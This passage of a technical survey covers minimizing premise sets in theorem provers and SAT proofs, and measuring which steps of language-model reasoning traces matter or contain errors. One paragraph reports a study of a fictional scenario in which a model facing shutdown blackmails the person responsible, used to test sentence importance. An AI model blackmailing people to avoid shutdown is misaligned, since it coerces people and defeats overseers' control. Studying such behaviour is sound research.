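In the first section's experiment, Vampire proved 548 theorems when given the whole earlier library. Alama and colleagues then trained a new selector on the minimized lists. It rates a premise by comparing the new goal with every earlier theorem, using a similarity measure called a kernel and a learned weight for each comparison. With the premises this selector chose, Vampire proved 824 theorems, 50% more.

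Several improvements contributed to that figure. It counts the theorems proved in either of two five-second runs, one with the top 40 premises and one with the top 100. Alama and colleagues chose the pair of cutoffs that together proved the most theorems. A single ten-second run with the top 60 premises proved 795. Naive Bayes, the simpler method described earlier, proved 788 with two runs when trained on the same lists, so the new algorithm accounts for only 36 of the 276 additional theorems.

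Most of the gain therefore came simply from learning from past proofs. The share due to minimization is unknown, because the researchers didn't train either selector on the older overestimates. The most direct evidence that extra premises do harm is still the comparison in the first section, where Vampire proved 8% more theorems with the minimized lists than with the overestimated ones.

### Minimal for a particular checker

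Alama and colleagues call their lists truly minimal "with respect to the power of the proof checker". They repeatedly tested whether Mizar accepts a written proof with certain facts available, not whether the theorem follows from those facts. If a checker has the law m + n = n + m built in, deletion will remove that law from every list. A checker without the law built in would reject proofs that rely on the shorter list.

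Minimization also leaves the written proof unchanged. If the proof derives g by way of b, minimizing its environment will never lead to c and "c implies g", because the text would no longer make sense without a and b. The minimized environment contains what this proof needs when this program checks it.

The same difficulty arises when a hammer transfers a proof from one program to another. Kaliszyk (2015) points out in *Learning Assisted Automated Reasoning* that the facts an automated prover uses to find a proof may not be enough to recreate it in the proof assistant. For example, a minimal list for the prover E may omit a fact that Isabelle's own proof methods need. Some hammers therefore copy the prover's individual steps instead of passing on only the list of facts.

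### Trimming proofs of unsatisfiability

A SAT solver is a program that searches for values that make a formula of true-or-false variables true. Anyone can quickly check the values it finds, but if it reports that none exist, it needs to supply a proof. The solver derives new clauses from the formula until it reaches the empty clause, which no values can satisfy, and the proof is essentially a log of these clauses. *Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023) explains that the solver logs nearly all of them because it can't predict which ones will matter.

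DRAT-trim shortens such logs while checking them. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes the program and the format it reads, which the annual SAT competitions use to validate results. The program works backwards from the empty clause. It marks that clause as needed, then finds and marks earlier clauses that are enough to justify it. It moves up the log, doing the same for every marked clause and skipping the rest. The marked lines of the log form a trimmed proof, and the marked clauses of the original formula form an unsatisfiable core, a subset that is contradictory on its own.

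The core depends on which consequences the checker derives first. Suppose the formula consists of the six premises and "not g", and the solver logs b and then the empty clause. To justify the empty clause, the checker might first use "not g" and "c implies g" to rule out c, which is a premise. It then marks those three statements and skips b, which drops out of the proof. But it might instead first derive g from b and "b implies g", which contradicts "not g". It then marks b, and must also mark a and "a implies b" to justify b.

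*Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) uses this to get several cores from a single log. That wouldn't be possible with a resolution proof, an older format, because it records which clauses each step came from.

Trimming needs only one pass through the log and doesn't require running the solver again. But the core may not be minimal, because the logged proof may use clauses that another proof doesn't need. Deletion can then reduce the core further, from a much better starting point than the full formula.

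Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, show how large such proofs can get. The problem is whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. A computer can check the division for 7,824 in a second. The proof for 7,825 took about two days on 800 processor cores and fills almost 200 terabytes. They published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. The certificate takes up about three thousand times less storage, but the proof still has the same number of steps.

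They also removed premises before the search began. If a number occurs in only one triple, it can always go in whichever group keeps that triple divided, so the triple can't cause a contradiction and they dropped it. Repeating this reduced the formula from 18,944 clauses to 14,672.

Another of their steps doesn't follow from the formula. They assumed that 2,520, the number that occurs in the most triples, is in the first group. This is harmless because the two groups are interchangeable, and the DRAT format permits such steps as long as they can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. But whether a step meets that condition depends on the whole formula. A new clause that put 2,520 in the second group would make the step invalid. Adding a clause can therefore break this proof, even though it can't make an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable.

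### When a prover runs out of time

The methods in this section assume that every test has a reliable answer. A SAT solver can in principle always provide one. But hammers use provers for first-order logic, which has statements about "all" and "some" objects, and no program can recognize every first-order goal that doesn't follow from its premises. A minimizer therefore has to stop the prover after a while, and if the prover hasn't found a proof by then, it may only have needed more time.

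In Meyer and Blanchette's version, the limit is the first successful run's time plus 200 milliseconds, unless the user set a lower one. Suppose the first run takes 1 second. If the prover needs 1.5 seconds to find a proof without some fact, the minimizer stops it after 1.2 seconds and keeps the fact. The program can report whether a run timed out or the prover found the goal unprovable, but the minimizer treats both as failures.

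These errors can leave unneeded facts in the final list, but the list is still sufficient, because the minimizer removes a fact only after the prover has found a proof without it. On the Isabelle users' mailing list, Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Blanchette and colleagues discuss an example in which Isabelle reported "unused theorems" in proofs that Sledgehammer had just minimized. Blanchette suggested raising the 200 milliseconds to 2,000, which would make minimization slower.

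A time limit also undermines the argument that one pass is enough, because whether the prover finds a proof in time isn't monotonic. Adding facts can make it fail, as Vampire's poor results with the whole Mizar library show. A fact that seemed necessary in a long list may be removable once other facts are gone and the prover runs faster, so a second pass can shorten the list further.

A shorter list doesn't always make the proof faster, though. Another user in the same discussion, Christian Sternagel, advised against blindly deleting the theorems that Isabelle marks as unused, because the proof often becomes quite a bit slower without them.

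## Which steps a model's answer depends on

A step in a reasoning trace is logically necessary if the argument would be invalid without it, and causally necessary if the model would answer differently without it. A careful reader can often judge logical necessity from the text, but establishing causal necessity requires an experiment on the model.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trace that shows the difference. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits stands for four binary digits, which gives 20. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 419,430, notes that this lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and arrives at 19. That is correct, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

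| | The answer would change without the step | The answer would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The argument needs the step | A partial result in a long multiplication, if the model has to answer at once and can't recalculate it | "2¹⁸ = 262,144", which the model knows anyway |
| The argument doesn't need the step | "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value … in decimal" | "Hmm, let's see" |

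Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of the planning sentence at bottom left, while the other three entries are expectations. The multiplication example shows that whether a step is causally necessary depends on what the model is allowed to do next. Without a partial result, a model may fail if it has to answer immediately, but it may work the result out again if it can keep writing.

### Replacing a step and continuing

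Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapt three definitions from Judea Pearl's work on causation:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a trace would lead the model to the right answer, in cases where the model would otherwise be wrong.
- The probability of necessity is the chance that the model would become wrong if a different step replaced one of its steps and it rewrote everything after that, in cases where the original trace leads to the right answer.
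- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the chance that the model is right with the original trace and wrong with the altered one.

If the original trace always leads to the right answer, the last of these is 1 − P(right answer after the replacement). Yu and colleagues use this formula whenever a trace reaches the right answer in one run, and doing so can overstate a step's importance. For example, if the model succeeds 90% of the time both with and without a certain step, the step has no effect on the success rate, but the formula gives it a score of 0.1.

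Their algorithm takes a question, its right answer and a trace:

1. Check that the trace leads to the right answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Put a different step in place of the first one, and sample k rollouts from there. The new text should not repeat the content of the old step.
3. Have a validation model score each rollout for its logic and coherence as well as its answer. The step's score is 1 minus the average.
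4. Keep the step if its score is above a threshold α, and otherwise drop it. Then go on to the next step.

The table shows the results when Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both the traces and the replacements. GSM8K covers school arithmetic, CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge, and MATH-500 and AIME cover competition mathematics.

| Problems | Steps before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
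| GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

### What the right answer contributes

The gains in accuracy can't come from pruning alone. The algorithm prunes only traces that already lead to the right answer, so at best those answers stay right. On AIME it removed almost nothing, yet accuracy rose by 6.6 points.

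The published pseudocode has no step that repairs a wrong trace, so the gains must come from something it leaves out. The most likely source is the new rollouts, combined with knowledge of which ones succeeded. If a model had a 90% chance of solving each problem, and someone with the answer key let it retry every failure once, its accuracy would rise to 99% without any improvement in its reasoning. Whatever the mechanism, the 97.0% figure is for traces produced with the answer key, which a model doesn't have when it faces a new question.

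In other tests, Yu and colleagues had the model answer new questions by itself. They trained three small models on pruned traces and, for comparison, on the same traces unpruned. A later section covers this kind of training.

| GSM8K accuracy | Before training | Unpruned traces | Pruned traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.9% | 83.4% | 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 87.5% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
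| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 92.6% | 89.8% | 92.4% |

Pruning raised scores by 0.1 to 2.6 points here, but two of the three models still ended slightly below where they started. Showing pruned examples in the prompt worked better on GSM8K, where it raised Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct from 93.6% to 99.5%, but on MATH-500 the same model fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. The prompt also told the model to be accurate and to leave out unnecessary steps, so the examples may not account for all of the gain.

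### Comparison with deleting premises

The algorithm resembles the deletion method for premises, but differs from it at almost every line.

| | Deleting premises | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A set from which the goal follows | A trace that led to the right answer once |
| Order | One pass, in any order | One pass, from first step to last |
| Change | Remove one premise and leave the others alone | Replace one step and rewrite everything after it |
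| Test | Does the goal still follow? | What is the average score of k rollouts? |
| Keep the item if | The goal no longer follows | The score is above α |
| Result, if every test is reliable | A minimal sufficient set | No guarantee of sufficiency or minimality |

The test shows whether the model can solve the problem without the replaced step, perhaps by a different method. It doesn't show whether the remaining original steps are enough, because the model rewrites everything after the replaced step. A 72-billion-parameter model can do much school arithmetic without writing it down, which may be why only two steps per problem remain on GSM8K.

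One pass is enough for premises because logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a premise never invalidates a proof. Adding a line to a trace, however, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a trace contains "so eight people are going" and later "no, I counted Ana twice, so seven". Deleting only the correction leaves the wrong number and probably a wrong answer. Deleting both lines does no harm if the model can count the people correctly from the question. A pass from the end of the trace would test the correction first and keep it, then delete the mistake. A second pass would be needed to remove the correction, which no longer has anything to correct. For the same reason, a trace may not be minimal even if no single line can be deleted, since two lines may be removable only together.

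Adding lines to a trace can make the right answer less likely. In the base-16 trace, the model's measured chance of eventually getting the right answer fell steadily as it wrote sentences 6 to 12, which count the digits and multiply by four.

Yu and colleagues discuss a monotonicity assumption, under which replacing a right step with a wrong one never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Two errors that cancel out would violate it. They avoid this assumption by assuming instead that the original trace always succeeds, which a single successful run can't establish.

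In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) come closer to true deletion. They remove steps from a trace without rewriting the others, ask the model to answer immediately, and accept a removal if at least four of five sampled answers are right. A second test rejects shortened traces that the model would have been unlikely to write. They also exclude problems that the model can solve without reasoning, delete lines that give away the answer, and cut each trace at the earliest point where the model can answer.

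The surviving steps made up 18–43% of this shortened trace, depending on the model, the problems and the order of deletion. The range was 18–31% when the order was calculated from the model's internal workings, 22–33% when it was random, and 31–43% when Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it from the text. Gemini's order did worse than the random one in all ten comparisons, which suggests that even a capable reader judges poorly which steps a model needs.

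A test with only five samples is noisy, so a set of steps that leads to the right answer only 70% of the time still has a 53% chance of passing. Since each accepted removal is permanent, lucky passes can accumulate and leave a set that is less reliable than the threshold implies. This method also needs the right answer, but only to define success.

### Thought anchors

Bogdan and colleagues looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

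In their main method, they sampled 100 rollouts from the point just before each sentence and 100 from the point just after it, then compared the final answers. Rollouts that began with a sentence of similar meaning didn't count as rollouts without the original sentence. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the share of rollouts without the sentence that give answer x, and q(x) is the share with it. If the model answers "19" in 30% of rollouts without a sentence and 80% with it, and otherwise answers "20", the divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It is zero if the sentence makes no difference.

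Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that abandon an earlier line of reasoning, had more influence by this measure than sentences that calculate or recall facts. In the base-16 trace, the most influential sentence proposed converting the number to decimal. Of five alternatives the model wrote at that point, two led to the right answer, and both also proposed converting the number.

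Earlier studies often interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. When Bogdan and colleagues tried this, calculations had the most influence, and the real importance of the decimal plan didn't show. A plan can't help a model that has to answer immediately, because it contains no result. A calculation's result can help, but a model that has adopted a plan would usually make the same calculation anyway.

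Two further methods involve examining the model's internals. Attention heads are components that control how much each word draws on earlier words. Bogdan and colleagues found "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones expressing plans, doubts or checks. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut its accuracy from 64% to 28% when those were receiver heads, and to 37% when they were other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the difference between the two groups was too small to be clear.

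The other method, attention suppression, hides one sentence from all later text and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. It therefore links pairs of sentences. In the base-16 trace, it linked the first doubt about "20" to the sentence that states the conflict with "19", and to the later explanation that leading zeros don't count.

The methods agree only loosely. The average rank correlation with the effects found by rollouts was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for suppression, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Suppression also gives the model input unlike what it normally receives, and a sentence's position in the trace affects its receiver-head score. The rollout estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten of the 100 rollouts start with a substantially different sentence.

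### Later tests and criticisms

The finding about plans and doubts has held up on other small models. Bogdan and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the rollout and receiver-head analyses on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same ten problems. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the receiver-head method to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and again finds that many of the influential sentences are plans or reflections. That paper doesn't test whether the sentences change the answer, so it supports only the attention result.

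Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort their surviving steps by function and found no clear pattern. This is compatible with Bogdan and colleagues' result, because Nikankin and colleagues made the model answer immediately, while Bogdan and colleagues let it continue.

A sentence's content can also return later in a rollout. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled until the content no longer returned, and counted how many attempts this took. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model due for shutdown can blackmail the person responsible. By the original measure, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When the researchers kept the content out completely, plans had the larger effects, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none (divergences of about 0.001 to 0.003).

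Macar and colleagues also found that replacement text should come from the model itself, generated at the point where it will be inserted. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, as did sentences copied from other traces. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. If inserting text from another source barely changes the answer, the reason may be that such text has little effect on the model, and the original step may still be important. This is a concern for one version of Yu and colleagues' algorithm, in which a second model writes the replacements.

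Rollouts are also less informative when a model nearly always succeeds. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer from any point in its trace, so every step seems unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing problems of medium difficulty, so their finding may not apply to problems that are easy for a model.

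The amount of computation is another limitation, since a trace of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much this lowers the model's probability for each later sentence of the existing trace. This takes about one pass through the text per sentence and generates no new text. The paper compares this method with attention suppression by deleting the sentences each ranks highest and measuring how much the probability of the later text falls. The method did better in 19 of 20 comparisons, across four models and five sets of problems. However, the test favours the method because both use the same measure of likelihood. The test also concerns the exact wording of one trace, and a model may reach the same answer in other words.

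### Why removing one step at a time misleads

Removing premises one at a time can give the wrong answer even without any noise, as the six-premise example shows. The goal g has two proofs that share no premises, so removing any one premise leaves at least one proof intact. The test therefore classifies all six as unnecessary, even though g doesn't follow when all six are removed.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. The answer in a reasoning trace is often overdetermined, because models check their work. The base-16 trace calculates 419,430 twice, in sentences 20 to 32 and in sentences 50 to 58. Deleting either result would leave the other. The model could also recalculate the number or find the answer by another method.

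A premise belongs to every sufficient set exactly when removing it alone makes the goal unprovable. The number of such premises is therefore a lower bound on how many a proof needs, and it can be zero. This affects how to interpret the results of deleting single steps from a model's trace. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which studied four reasoning models on mathematical problems, describes such deletions as a way to put an upper bound on the share of truly indispensable steps. That share can be tiny even if the model needs much of its trace, because two steps that can replace each other both count as dispensable.

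*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports how often removing a step changed a model's answer, for example 91% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K and 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 when classifying text as positive or negative.

The same paper concedes that a model with several independent routes to its answer would seem not to use its reasoning, but argues that this can't explain the lowest rates. It reasons that a rate of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes, which is implausible. But g has only two proofs and its rate is 0%, so two complete routes are enough to produce a rate that low. GPT-5.4 may well not need written reasoning for such an easy task, but the low rate doesn't prove it.

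If removing a step changes the answer, that is evidence that the answer depends on the step, provided that enough samples confirm the change and the edit didn't merely confuse the model. A null result, where the answer stays the same, is much weaker evidence that the step is unnecessary. Yu and colleagues' algorithm discards steps based on null results. Their text describes repeated pruning, but in their pseudocode the discarded steps stay in the trace while other steps are tested. Followed literally, the pseudocode could discard both copies of a calculation, because each copy makes the other unnecessary.

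### Testing groups of steps

Removing premises in pairs solves the problem for g. The six minimal repairs described in the previous section are all pairs, and every premise except d belongs to at least one of them. If g had a third proof that shared no premises with the other two, the test would have to remove premises in groups of three.

The number of groups to test rises quickly with group size. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. At 100 rollouts per pair, testing all the pairs would take over a million rollouts.

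Wei and colleagues also deleted random pairs of units, testing as many pairs as there were single deletions. This doubled the number of tests and improved their GSM8K scores by less than 1%. The small gain doesn't show that overdetermination is rare, because in a text of 144 units the extra tests would cover only 1.4% of the pairs. Their model of the results also adds up a separate effect for each unit, and such a sum can't represent "either this one or that one".

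Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, take every group of premises into account. If we add the premises one by one in a random order until g becomes provable, a premise's Shapley value is the chance that it completes a proof. For g, the values are 0.30 each for the two premises of the shorter proof, c and "c implies g", about 0.13 each for the three premises of the longer proof, and 0 for d, which neither proof needs.

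*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for teams of AI agents. If a team contains two copies of an agent, removing one at a time gives neither copy any credit, while Shapley values give them equal credit. *SkillShapley* (2026) tests Shapley values on written instructions for agents. Removing the instructions with the highest Shapley values lowered performance faster than removing those ranked highest by deleting one instruction at a time.

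Computing exact Shapley values requires testing every subset, which means 64 tests for six premises and more than 10⁴³ for 144 sentences. *SalaMAnder* (2025) therefore uses a random sample of subsets to estimate Shapley values for the mathematical expressions in a trace. Even exact values don't show which steps belong together. For example, g has one proof from two premises and another from three, but you can't tell that from its five positive values.

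Deleting steps cumulatively, as Nikankin and colleagues do, finds one group of steps that is enough for the answer and takes far less computation. With five samples per test, one pass through 144 sentences takes 720 short answers. If a calculation that the answer needs appears twice, deleting one copy makes the other necessary, so the pass keeps that one unless a noisy test passes by luck. Repeating the pass in a different order may find a different group.

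Cutting off the end of a trace takes even less computation. Zhai and colleagues made each model answer after its first step, then after its first two, and so on, and recorded the earliest point at which it was right. On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after that point. In six of eight combinations of model and problem set, the model was typically right after its first step.

But they didn't test the models with no steps. Where one step was enough, the model might have answered correctly without any reasoning, so the result doesn't show that the first step mattered. The earliest right answer may also have been a lucky guess that the model would have changed a few steps later, since a longer trace doesn't always make the right answer more likely.

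## Checking each step against its own premises

The experiments in the previous section show which steps affect a model's answer, but a step can affect the answer and still be wrong. To find a mistake, a reader or a model has to identify the earlier steps that each step relies on and check whether it follows from them. A premise link records that a step relies on a particular earlier step or given fact.

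Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had models cite the premises of each step as they wrote, in a format called Natural Program. A model then checks each step in a separate query containing only the step, its cited premises and a request for a yes-or-no verdict. This leaves out irrelevant lines that can mislead the checking model, but it works only for traces in that format.

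Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add the links afterwards, to ordinary step-by-step solutions. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. The premises of a step are a set of earlier steps with two properties:

- Verifiability: the set is enough to judge whether the step is correct.
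- Minimality: without any one of its members, the set is no longer enough.

This resembles a minimal sufficient set, except that the premises have to be enough to judge the step, not to derive it, because a miscalculated step still has premises even though it doesn't follow from them. A step can also have several minimal sets, for example when a trace contains two calculations of the same number and either one is enough.

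### A trace with an early mistake

Suppose a class sells 14 cakes for 6 euros each and 9 jars of jam for 4 euros each, after spending 30 euros on ingredients. A model works out the profit in five steps.

| Step | Premises | Judged from those alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cakes bring in 14 × 6 = 74 euros. | Question | Wrong: 14 × 6 = 84 | Mathematical error |
| 2. The jam brings in 9 × 4 = 36 euros. | Question | Right | Correct |
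| 3. Sales come to 74 + 36 = 110 euros. | 1, 2 | Follows | Accumulation error |
| 4. The jam alone pays for the ingredients, since 36 is more than 30. | Question, 2 | Follows | Correct |
| 5. The profit is 110 − 30 = 80 euros. | Question, 3 | Follows | Accumulation error |

Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish three types of error. A mathematical error is a mistake such as a miscalculation. A logical inconsistency is a step that doesn't fit its premises. An accumulation error is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. A model checks each step in isolation for mathematical errors, then against its premises for logical inconsistencies. No model is used to check for accumulation errors, because a program can find them by following the links between steps and their premises.

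The correct profit is 90 euros, and only steps 1, 3 and 5 need to change. A method that treats everything after the first error as wrong would also reject steps 2 and 4. A step with an accumulation error can still be true. If the trace went on to conclude that the class can afford a 75-euro trip, that would be true, but the trace wouldn't have established it.

Stopping at the first error can also miss later ones. In an example from *Graph of Verification* (2025), a reasoning trace tracks a person's place in an order. It moves the person ahead two places from 6th but gives 8th instead of 4th. It then correctly moves them back three places, from 8th to 11th. Finally, it makes a new mistake by moving them ahead one place from 11th and giving 12th instead of 10th.

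### How well models find premises

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built PERL, a collection of 607 solutions to school and competition problems, based on output from Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 203 reach the right answer and 214 reach a wrong one. The other 190 were correct before GPT-4o inserted an error and adjusted the later steps to match.

OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors. It classed 2,134 steps as correct, 321 as mathematical errors, 443 as logical inconsistencies and 741 as accumulation errors, which are valid steps with bad premises. Accumulation errors therefore made up about half of the faulty steps. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five.

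The researchers tried two ways of finding premises. In the aggregative method, a model receives the question and all the steps so far, then lists all the new step's premises at once. In the dyadic method, the model checks each earlier step separately. The table gives results for the aggregative method. Precision is the share of the model's listed premises that o1-preview also listed, and recall is the share of o1-preview's premises that the model listed.

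| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6% | 89.3% | 51.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3% | 97.6% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4% | 63.5% | 55.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1% | 95.4% | 72.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% | 86.2% | 57.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 94.4% | 69.4% | 89.8% |

The larger models missed few premises but listed too many, especially on the harder MATH problems. All six models date from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

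Asking about pairs usually lowered precision. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o's recall rose from 93.7% to 99.0%, but its precision fell from 89.4% to 75.3%. On the altered solutions, GPT-4o-mini's recall fell from 86.7% to 54.0%, and its precision also fell. The models often listed indirect premises. In the example, this would mean linking step 5 to step 1, although step 5 uses only the total from step 3.

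The dyadic method also works badly when a step depends on several facts together. Checking step 3 requires both step 1 and step 2. The published formula includes an earlier step only if that step alone makes the new one verifiable, so taken literally, it would leave step 3 with no premises. The method also requires many checks, since a trace of 100 steps has 4,950 pairs.

### How much the links help to find errors

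Mukherjee and colleagues then compared two ways for a model to label steps. In the first, the model saw the whole solution so far and chose a label. In the second, it found each step's premises and judged the step from those. The table shows the share of steps in MATH problems that each method labelled correctly, in the same order.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Altered solutions | Right solutions | Reported average |
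|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 → 52.2% | 60.3 → 59.8% | 90.6 → 51.0% | 60.2 → 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 → 70.9% | 72.8 → 79.3% | 96.2 → 77.9% | 69.8 → 75.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.2 → 69.5% | 67.9 → 79.9% | 99.8 → 90.8% | 67.5 → 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 → 70.1% | 68.4 → 76.7% | 98.6 → 91.8% | 66.5 → 76.5% |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 6 to 16 percentage points. Across seven models and four sets of problems, the average rose in 27 of 28 comparisons, by as much as 17 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on MATH.

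These averages favour the method because it lowers accuracy on correct solutions, which appear to make up less than a fifth of each average. On MATH, the method raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 15 points on wrong solutions and lowered it by 18 on correct ones. If more than about 46% of the solutions were correct, the model would label more steps correctly by reading the whole solution. For GPT-4o, the threshold is about 74%.

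Much of the gain also comes from detecting accumulation errors. In wrong GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o identified 13.2% of these when it read the whole solution and 44.9% when it checked each step against its premises. For other errors, the figure rose only from 48.2% to 55.1%. The program that follows the links accounts for much of the gain, since the model no longer has to keep track of which earlier steps were wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the models gained from seeing fewer irrelevant lines.

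Formal logic, where software can check every inference, provides better evidence for judging steps in isolation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that models often make a faulty inference when writing a proof but reject the same inference when they see it alone.

### Missing links and extra links

If the link from step 5 to step 3 is missing, a checker gets "110 − 30 = 80" with no source for the 110, so a valid step looks unsupported. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore consider recall more important than precision, arguing that an extra premise doesn't make a step harder to verify.

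An extra premise would not make a sound checker reject a valid step, because logic is monotonic, but it can distract a model. It can also pass on an error. If step 1 is wrong and a model mistakenly links step 4 to it, the program will label step 4 an accumulation error, even though everything step 4 uses is right.

The links are a model's guesses, and some systems treat them as guesses. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to give each link a confidence between 0 and 1 and to omit any link below 0.3. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instructs DeepSeek V4 Pro to list only the premises that the step can't be derived without. This instruction describes the deletion test for minimal sets, but the model estimates the outcome instead of running the test.

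Recent models seem to guess the links between steps well, at least in error-free solutions. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, had GPT-5.2 link the steps of 1,179 mathematical solutions and checked 210 steps by hand. The links were right for 94% to 100% of these steps, depending on the difficulty of the problems. None of the solutions contained errors, so the links may be less accurate in a trace that does.

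Even a correct link shows only what the written step needs, not what the model used to reach it. A model may have reached the profit of 80 euros without using the line that gives the total. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which builds graphs of such links for questions about documents, treats the graphs as part of a model's output and not as a record of its hidden reasoning.

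### Handing the verdict to a solver

In PARC, a model also judges whether each step follows from its premises. Other systems translate the step and its premises into formal logic and use a solver to check the step. *LogicGraph* (2026) does this with the theorem prover Prover9, using only the premises a step cites. One of its error categories is a step that doesn't cite all the premises it needs.

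Ordinary traces leave many premises unstated, so a strict solver would reject most of their steps. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, have a model fill the gaps. Their system processes each step as follows:

1. A model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, the step is untranslatable.
2. The solver Z3, which handles arithmetic as well as logic, compares the formula with what the trace has established so far. If they conflict, the step is a contradiction.
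3. If the formula follows, the system accepts the step.
4. Otherwise, a model proposes extra premises from the question, the supplied documents or common sense, and Z3 tries again. If the formula still doesn't follow, the step is ungrounded.

In one example, a trace contains the claim that Charlie was born in 2005 and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. Z3 can't derive the age limit until the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. A reader can then see and question that premise.

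Steps 2 and 3 test different things. In the six-premise example from the first section, g is consistent with premise a, because both can be true at once, but it doesn't follow from a.

The two tests are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that if the trace had claimed Charlie is at most 15, their system would have found a contradiction. But an age of 10 satisfies both "at most 18" and "at most 15", so by their own definitions the claim is unsupported, not contradictory.

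The difference matters more for the system in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which finds premises by the aggregative method, checks factual claims by searching the web, and checks logic with Z3. Chen and colleagues describe the logic check as testing whether the premises and conclusion are satisfiable together, and they say that any logical leap makes the result unsatisfiable. A check that works as described would catch contradictions but miss most leaps, because an unsupported conclusion is usually compatible with its premises.

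Chen and colleagues tested the system on 13 long traces containing 1,171 human-labelled, checkable sentences. It found 80.1% of the errors, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8%. But only 30.6% of the sentences the system flagged were wrong, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The researchers accepted false alarms to miss fewer errors because they expect a person to review the flags.

Almost half of the false alarms (44.48%) spread along premise links from an earlier false alarm. In one trace, the web search found a claim that resembled a statement about sums of consecutive integers but wasn't equivalent to it. The system marked the statement as refuted, which led it to flag 18 sentences in a row. Showing people the links lets them trace such a run back to its source and dismiss it all at once.

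### How translation goes wrong

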